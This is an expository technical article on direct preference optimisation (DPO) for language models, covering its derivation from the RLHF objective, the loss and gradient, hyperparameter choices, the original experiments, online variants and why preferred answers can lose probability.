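# Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its tendency to over-optimise style

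## Background: fine-tuning and preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge has marked one answer in each pair as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI had used to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Developers apply DPO late in training, to a model that already writes fluently.

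DPO reliably changes a model's style, meaning the length, layout and tone of its answers, which can change while the factual content stays the same. It can also push a preferred style so far that answers become less accurate, summaries become less faithful to their sources, or the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Researchers call it over-optimisation when training continues past the point where further gains on the trained measure lower the quality it was meant to track.

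### The probability of an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in its place after the ones before it. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners take logarithms, and the product becomes a sum:

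$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $T$ the number of tokens. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model as a probability distribution over answers. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.09, the product of the three. Its log-probability is the sum of their natural logarithms, −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, which is −2.41. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so each additional token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. An answer of 100 tokens with probability 0.5 each has a log-probability of about −69, and one of 200 such tokens has about −139, although each token is equally predictable. Length therefore affects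 the log-probabilities that DPO uses, regardless of whether judges prefer long or short answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest use of this quantity. The developer collects prompts with good example answers and adjusts the model to raise $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for each one, by raising the probability of every token in the answer given the tokens before it. A base model trained on web text may continue a question with more questions, as a web page might, and SFT teaches it to reply instead. According to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly 10,000 SFT examples, mostly written by people, while the open model Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million, mostly machine-written.

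Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has two limits. First, a person or another model has to write the good answers, and Rafailov and colleagues note that it is often easier to get people to compare two answers than to get experts to write one. Second, the SFT loss uses no examples of bad answers. Other answers lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one, and the developer cannot directly choose which ones do.

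### Preference pairs and where they come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. Papers usually write it as $(x, y_w, y_l)$, with $w$ for the winner and $l$ for the loser. For example, a prompt might ask what causes the tides. One answer explains them in two sentences, while the other has a heading, five bullet points and one more correct fact. A labeller picks the longer answer. The pair records only that choice, not whether the labeller made it because of the extra fact, the bullet points or the length, or whether they hesitated. A method that uses only the pair has to treat every difference between the two answers as a possible reason for the choice.

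In the original form of RLHF, people did the labelling. A reward model, trained to score answers as a judge would, can replace them, and so can a general-purpose language model with written instructions for judging. According to Lambert, most popular DPO datasets are now synthetic and use a design that the UltraFeedback dataset pioneered, in which a strong model rates the outputs of other models. AI judges are cheap and can work without breaks, but their biases, such as a preference for longer text, affect the labels. Some recent datasets, including the one for the Olmo 3 models, pair the output of a strong model with that of a weak one.

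The source of the answers matters as well as the source of the labels. On-policy answers are sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy answers come from other models or from people. Rafailov and colleagues start on-policy, sampling two answers per prompt from the fine-tuned model, but they expected developers to reuse public datasets in practice. If the model that wrote the answers is not available, they advise first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen answers, to narrow the gap between the model and the data.

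Off-policy pairs may contrast two kinds of text that the model would never write, and so provide little information about which of its own likely answers are better. For this reason, Tülu 3 mixed answers from its own model into a larger pool. Later work on Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 favoured the view that the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than which models wrote them; Lambert treats the question as unsettled. On-policy data also become outdated, because standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, and after some training the model no longer writes like the model that produced them. Online variants of DPO sample fresh answers during training.

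### From choices to scores

To learn from pairs, a training method needs some link between a choice and a number. Nearly all work on DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

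The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability approaches 100% as the gap grows but never reaches it.

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards. The derivation of DPO uses this fact to cancel a term that is hard to compute.

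The Bradley-Terry model also simplifies how people judge. It puts all answers to a prompt on a single scale, as if everyone shared one taste, with some noise around it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that conventional DPO assumes uniform preferences among annotators, which can tilt the trained model towards the majority. If 73% of annotators always want a bulleted list and 27% never do, Bradley-Terry gives the same score gap of 1 as it would if every annotator chose the list 73% of the time.

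### Reward models and the KL penalty

RLHF, the route that DPO shortens, has three steps. The developer begins with supervised fine-tuning, then collects preference pairs and trains a reward model on them. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer on top that puts out a single number instead of a next token. Its loss for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

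that is, the negative logarithm of the probability that Bradley-Terry gives to the labeller's actual choice. A reward model that scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one incurs a loss of 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round by 1 point, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Lambert reports that InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for this last step. Its algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model. Reinforcement learning is necessary because writing an answer means choosing discrete tokens, and ordinary gradient methods cannot pass a signal back through those choices.

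Reward alone would be a dangerous target. A reward model is reliable only for text like the text on which it was trained, and a policy under strong pressure will find odd answers with undeserved high scores. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned starting point. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

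where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and beta ($\beta$) sets the strength of the penalty. A large beta keeps the policy close to its starting point; a small one lets it travel further in pursuit of reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty besides the reliability of the reward model: it preserves variety in the answers, and it prevents a collapse onto a single high-scoring reply.

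$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here, it is the average log ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, taken over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every answer.

A case with two outcomes makes this concrete. Suppose that a model can answer a certain prompt either as a bulleted list or as prose, and that the reference model does each half of the time. After training, the policy writes lists 90% of the time. The divergence is

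$$0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

If the two models' roles were swapped, the figure would be 0.511. The divergence depends on direction, so it is not strictly a distance, although Lambert notes in the regularisation chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people in the field commonly call it one. In the same chapter, Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular way of restraining RLHF as of 2026.

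The example also shows how strongly beta affects the result. If the reward model scores lists exactly 1 point above prose, Bradley-Terry implies that labellers choose the list in 73% of comparisons. With beta at 1, the policy that maximises the objective also writes lists 73% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the best policy writes lists more than 99.99% of the time, even though labellers choose prose in about one comparison in four. This happens without any error in the reward model or the optimisation.

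RLHF in this form takes a lot of compute. The developer has to train several models and keep sampling from one of them throughout the last step, and PPO needs another model, a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. DPO optimises the same objective with a loss computed directly from the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

### DPO in current training pipelines

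DPO spread quickly among developers of open models once they found that it needs unusually small learning rates. Lambert dates the breakthrough to Zephyr-β in October 2023 and counts Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant. Developers rarely use DPO alone. It is part of post-training, which usually means everything done to a base model after it has learned to predict text. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert divides post-training into three methods: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR the reward comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests, so it doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

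The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, show how these methods are used together. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document the whole process, including the data and intermediate checkpoints. Their reasoning model goes through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and they report gains at each stage. They credit DPO with extending the model's reasoning beyond what SFT could achieve and with preparing it for reinforcement learning. All post-training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about nine of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model.

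Frontier developers have shifted their emphasis towards reinforcement learning. The training recipe for DeepSeek R1, published in January 2025, centred on large-scale RLVR, and Lambert's outline of it contains no DPO stage. Several developers in 2026, following Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, train a set of specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning, then combine their skills in one model by distillation, in which a student model learns from the specialists' assessment of its own outputs. In the November talk, Lambert cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The leading laboratories do not publish their full recipes, so it is hard to say how much they still use DPO.

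Outside those laboratories, DPO is still a sensible default. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO or its relatives, using synthetic pairs, because they are simple to implement and perform well for the effort. The Tülu 3 pipeline suggests what developers gain from DPO. It used about a million preference pairs, then only some 10,000 prompts for RLVR. The reinforcement learning stage sharpened core skills such as mathematics. The preference stage also helped with these skills, but Lambert says its substantial effect was on "chattiness", as measured by Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval 2, which compare models by which answer a judge prefers.

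## How DPO trains without a separate reward model

The last step of RLHF is to find the policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the fact that this problem has an exact mathematical solution. Each reward function has one best policy, and from a policy one can derive a reward function for which it is the best. Using this reward function in the loss for training a reward model turns it into a loss for training the policy.

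### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt $x$, and suppose that every possible answer $y$ already has a reward $r(x,y)$. The KL divergence is an average log ratio, so the whole objective fits inside one average. Dividing it by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

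The denominator is the reference model's probability for the answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not generally add up to 1 over all answers, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their sum makes them one. That sum is the normalising constant:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so bringing it in shifts the objective by a constant and leaves the best policy unchanged. Apart from that constant, the objective is now the KL divergence between the policy and the normalised distribution. That divergence is lowest when the two are identical, so the best policy is the normalised distribution itself:

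$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula gives the 73% in the earlier example of bulleted lists and prose. With a reward of 1 for lists, a reward of 0 for prose and beta set to 1, the products are 0.5 × 2.718 = 1.359 for lists and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for prose. Their sum, $Z(x)$, is 1.859, so the probability of a list is 1.359 / 1.859, or 73%.

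This step assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over answers, but a real network can produce only the distributions that some setting of its weights allows. It also requires the reference model to give every answer a probability above zero, because no reward can raise a probability of zero. Language models meet this second condition in theory, since they give every token a nonzero probability.

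The formula was known before DPO, but it was hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token answers.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

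This step is algebra and assumes only that beta is above zero. The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which is positive for answers the policy makes more likely than the reference model does and negative for answers it makes less likely. The second term still contains the intractable sum, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no generality by considering only rewards that have the form of a log ratio between two language models. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy, and each family of equivalent functions contains exactly one that is a pure log ratio. Any pattern of preferences that fits the Bradley-Terry model therefore has an implicit reward that reproduces it.

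The next step assumes that labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

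$Z(x)$ cancels because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. Scores for single answers, or comparisons between answers to different prompts, would leave it in the formula.

### The loss, with an example

The best policy $\pi^{*}$ is unknown, so DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Training looks for the weights that give the recorded choices the highest probability. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and it treats the pairs as a fair sample of how labellers choose. The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability over the $N$ pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

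$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, computed with the model in training. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Consider a pair partway through training, with beta at 0.1:

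| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −38 | −42 |
| Change | +2 | −4 |
| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6. The policy's implied chance that a labeller picks the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.6)$, about 65%, and the loss is 0.437. When training began, the policy was identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards were zero for every pair. The implied chance was therefore 50% and the loss was 0.693, regardless of which answer the reference model assigns a higher probability.

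The loss depends only on the difference between how much the two answers' log-probabilities have changed from the reference model, so a lower loss does not guarantee that the policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. In the example it does, with log-probabilities of −38 for the chosen answer and −42 for the rejected one. If the reference log-probability of the chosen answer had been −50 instead, the same changes would have produced the same loss of 0.437, but the chosen answer would have ended at −48, still much less likely than the rejected answer at −42.

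### The gradient

The gradient shows what each training step does. The derivative of $\log \sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(-u)$, and the reference model contributes nothing because its weights do not change. The result is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

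Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the last bracket pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The chosen answer can still become less likely if the rejected one falls faster. The factor in front of the bracket sets how much each pair counts. It starts at 0.5 and, in the example, falls to 0.35 once the margin reaches 0.6. It is 0.88 for a pair in the wrong order with a margin of −2, and below 0.01 for a pair with a margin of 5.

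Training gives the most weight to preference pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly, and very little to pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model's text can degenerate without this weighting.

### The training procedure

A standard DPO run goes as follows:

1. Fine-tune the base model on example answers.
2. Collect preference pairs or take an existing dataset.
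3. Make a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model to serve as the reference model.
4. For a batch of pairs, compute the log-probability of each answer under the policy and under the reference model.
5. Compute the margins and the loss, then update the policy's weights.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, usually for one to three passes through the data.

During steps 4 to 6, the model only assigns probabilities to answers that already exist, which takes far less time than generating them. The reference model's probabilities for these answers never change, so a developer can compute them once and store them. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 6* that doing so cuts peak memory use by about half.

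*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reports that training runs on a model with 7 billion parameters typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors.

### Beta and the learning rate

Beta sets how far the policy has to move from the reference model to reach a given margin. A margin of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability that the labeller prefers the chosen answer. With beta at 0.1, reaching that margin requires the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities to grow by 10 relative to the reference model, which multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by about 22,000. With beta at 1, the gap has to grow by only 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A small beta therefore permits large departures from the reference model, as it does in the original objective.

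However, the DPO loss does not measure the KL divergence on the policy's own answers. Reinforcement learning applies its KL penalty to fresh samples throughout training, and some developers adjust the penalty's strength during the run. Lambert calls the KL distance in DPO "static" because the dataset and the chosen beta determine the solution that training moves towards. The learning rate, which scales each update, and the number of updates also affect how close a run comes to that solution.

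The best beta varies widely between set-ups. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, while *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched values from 0.005 to 1. The recipe for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, which *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reuses, sets beta to 5. Its loss divides each log-probability by the length of the answer, so for answers of 200 tokens, a beta of 5 corresponds to 0.025 in the standard loss.

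Learning rates have varied less. The original default was $10^{-6}$. Tunstall and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for Zephyr, a fortieth of the rate they used for supervised fine-tuning. Lambert notes in *RLHF progress*, a 2023 Interconnects newsletter post, that this rate was so low it confused many practitioners, who usually start from $3 \times 10^{-4}$. Tülu 2 used Zephyr's settings on a model ten times as large, and the first run succeeded.

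One possible reason such small steps are enough is that small changes in token probabilities add up over a whole answer. If both answers are 200 tokens long and beta is 0.1, a margin of 1 can come from raising the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and lowering the rejected answer's by 5. Spread evenly, this changes each token's probability by only about 2.5%. A large step could change the model far more than is needed to fit the pairs.

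Several later recipes stayed close to Zephyr's rate. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses $5 \times 10^{-7}$ by default, and *Tulu 3* (2024) uses the same rate for its smaller model and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for its 70-billion-parameter model. This rate is conventional, but Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter recipe uses $10^{-6}$, and *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) got its best results at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ on a paraphrase-recognition task, although the other rates it tried did almost as well. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) searches over learning rate and beta together for each model, which is safer than using one value for all model sizes.

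### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. These results led developers to take up the method but are now mainly of historical interest.

In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier's scores to form six preference pairs from each set. They compared methods over 22 training runs with different settings, measuring reward and KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence.

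DPO also beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier. That version optimised the same objective with a perfect reward, so its shortfall must have come from the optimisation, not errors in a reward model. The experiment shows that DPO was easier to optimise than the PPO implementations of the time, on a task where the reward was a single, simple property of the text.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model, and the human preferences were between summaries from a different, similarly trained model. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%. At higher temperatures, PPO's results could fall to the level of the base model, while DPO's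 held up much better. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen summaries did not significantly improve the results, so the rejected summaries seem to have supplied useful information.

People also compared DPO and PPO summaries directly and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. If the 272 responses were independent, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the advantage is probably real but could be small. The same study tested GPT-4 as a judge and found that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. With a simple prompt, however, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers used a prompt that also asked for concision.

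They then applied the same two models to news articles without further training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and PPO won 26%. Both did much worse than they had on Reddit posts, but DPO kept its lead.

The dialogue task used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies GPT-4 rated above the dataset's chosen replies. It did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. This task had no working PPO baseline, because the PPO model the researchers found online did no better than the untuned base model.

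During dialogue training, DPO's win rate rose quickly and later fell slightly. In their discussion, Rafailov and colleagues raised but did not answer the questions of whether the decline was reward over-optimisation and how that problem would appear in a method with no separate reward model.

### What "no reward model" means

In DPO, the reward is implicit in the policy. Anyone with the trained policy and the reference model can compute the reward for any answer from the log-probability each model assigns to it. Developers log these rewards during training.

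The model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* reports typical results. On held-out pairs, the implicit reward averaged −0.86 for chosen answers and −1.53 for rejected ones, and its ranking matched the labels for 74% of pairs. The average margin was 0.66 and the average loss was 0.547. A pair with a margin of 0.66 would have a loss of 0.417, but the average loss is higher because wrongly ordered pairs raise it more than correctly ordered pairs lower it. Both average rewards are negative, so even the chosen answers had become less likely, on average, than under the reference model.

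Other models may still rate or label the answers before DPO begins. Zephyr's pairs came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. Tunstall and colleagues used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one, with no human labelling. In the sentiment experiment, the classifier that labelled the pairs was in effect a reward model. In both cases, the policy can learn the labelling model's biases from the pairs.

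Without a separate reward model, DPO loses a way to score new answers to prompts that nobody has labelled. In the TL;DR experiment, only PPO trained on extra prompts of this kind. Google DeepMind researchers quoted in the Interconnects post argue that RLHF relies on two approximations: that a single score per answer can stand in for pairwise preferences, and that a reward model remains accurate on new text the policy writes. DPO avoids the second but still depends heavily on the first.

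### Where the equivalence with RLHF breaks

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum, though it is often summarised as showing that they do the same thing. Whether either method reaches that optimum depends on what the models can represent and how much data there is.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, first suppose unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They then compare the two methods by how well the resulting policy does on the original objective with the true reward:

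| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | Both reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO | Either can do better |

RLHF passes the reward model's errors on to the policy, so DPO avoids a source of error when only the reward model is too limited. If the policy is the only part that is too limited, RLHF can still learn the correct reward and then find the best policy the model can represent. DPO instead fits the preferences as closely as its policy allows, which doesn't always produce the highest reward.

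Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a small case of this kind. Three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number, and raising it makes A more likely and B less likely. Almost all the preference pairs compare A with C.

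DPO raises the number so that A beats C as often as it does in the data. This also lowers the probability of B, the best answer. If beta is 1 and the pairs compare only A with C, A's probability rises to 67%, B's drops to 9%, and the average true reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. This happens even though the preferences contain no errors, and more of the same data would not help. If some comparisons included B, a separate reward model could learn all three scores, and reinforcement learning would then lower the number.

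A real model has billions of adjustable weights, so it is far less constrained than this example. But it still has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, and a change that makes one answer more likely affects many others. How often this reverses preferences in practice has to be tested. Gopalan and colleagues modified DPO to account for the problem, and their version matched held-out human preferences better than standard DPO.

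Limited data also causes a problem, because most datasets contain each pair only once, with one label. The chosen response therefore wins 100% of the observed comparisons for that pair, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts 100% only if the margin is infinite. If the model can fit every pair separately, the loss keeps falling as the margins grow, whatever the value of beta. The KL penalty then becomes ineffective, and only small learning rates, few passes over the data and the need to fit many pairs at once keep the policy near the reference model.

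Shi and colleagues also find that DPO can need more data than a reward model to learn the same preferences. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while the policy has to express the same information through its choice of each token, accounting for how the answer is likely to continue. A simple reward can therefore be complicated for the policy to learn. Shi and colleagues prove this difference in data requirements for a constructed task with two-token answers, in which only a few of many features affect the reward.

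Their experiments with GPT-2-large support the same conclusion. They trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset. As the number of pairs fell, the reward models recovered the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. These were small models on narrow tasks, and larger comparisons of DPO with reinforcement learning have produced mixed results.

### Online DPO

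Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which become outdated as the policy changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) says fixed data is used because gathering human feedback is costly and slow.

Online DPO collects new preference pairs during training instead of using a fixed set. At each step, the current policy writes two answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the developer updates the policy with the ordinary DPO loss. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger language model as the judge. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the method averages the two results so that position does not decide the outcome. The reference model remains the original fine-tuned model.

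Because the policy now generates the data it trains on, a complete gradient would account for how the weights affect which answers appear. Guo and colleagues leave out that effect and treat each sampled pair as if it came from a fixed dataset. This keeps the update as simple as in standard DPO and avoids the machinery that PPO needs.

A test with Google's PaLM 2 models compared online DPO with standard DPO. On TL;DR summaries, human raters preferred online DPO 64% of the time and standard DPO 8% of the time; the rest were ties. The figures were 59% and 20% for helpful dialogue, and 60% and 4% for harmless dialogue. These differences are large, but the experiment changed two things. Online DPO learned from fresh answers labelled by a large model, while standard DPO learned from older answers labelled by people. Some of the gain may therefore be due to the change of labeller.

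Fresh pairs bring the training objective closer to the one that RLHF optimises. Shi and colleagues show that with suitable sampling, the online DPO loss approximates the true objective, as long as rewards are not too large and the implicit reward already fits them fairly well. Online sampling cannot make up for a policy that is unable to express the best behaviour. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also warns that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable and sharply reduce performance.

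The main drawback is that the model has to generate text throughout training and a judge has to assess it, which brings back much of the computation that DPO was meant to avoid. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, reduces this computation by predicting which prompts will yield useful pairs, rather than generating answers for all of them. The method judges usefulness by estimating how large a gradient a pair would produce, so it skips pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin. On models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this cut the computation to about a third without loss of quality. The method uses a separate reward model to pick the chosen and rejected answers.

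## Why the preferred answer can become less likely

The DPO loss depends on a pair only through its margin, so it can improve while both answers lose probability. Suppose that beta is 0.1 and that training changes one pair as follows:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −45 | −53 |
| Change | −5 | −15 |
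| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The margin is −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1.0, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313. Yet the chosen answer is now about 148 times less likely than at the start, because $e^5 \approx 148$. The rejected answer is about 3.3 million times less likely. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen by 5 and the rejected answer's had fallen by 5.

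Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It also appears in the Zephyr model card, where the average reward for chosen answers is negative.

A drop by a factor of 148 is small when spread over a long answer. If the chosen answer has 100 tokens, its average token probability falls only from about 67% to 64%. The model was also already very unlikely to produce that exact answer, since a log-probability of −40 is a probability of about 4 in a billion billion. The probabilities of all answers must still add up to one, so other answers become more likely, and which ones do matters more than the size of the drop.

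### How one update lowers both answers

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. A DPO step moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

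The dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large when a weight change that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. The margin grows by the chosen answer's change minus the rejected answer's, which equals $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$ and is never negative. But the chosen answer loses probability whenever the dot product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. If $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 3 and their dot product is 1.8, the chosen answer changes by −0.8 units and the rejected one by −7.2, so the margin grows by 6.4.

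Razin and colleagues derive a similar expression from the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors a network computes from the text so far and uses to predict the next token. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these vectors over all positions in the chosen and rejected answers. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The derivation treats the embeddings as freely adjustable and sets several coefficients to one, so the researchers tested the score on real models. They sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by score, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, and trained a separate model on each subset. Subsets with higher scores always produced more displacement. Training on the lowest-scoring subset made the chosen answers more likely.

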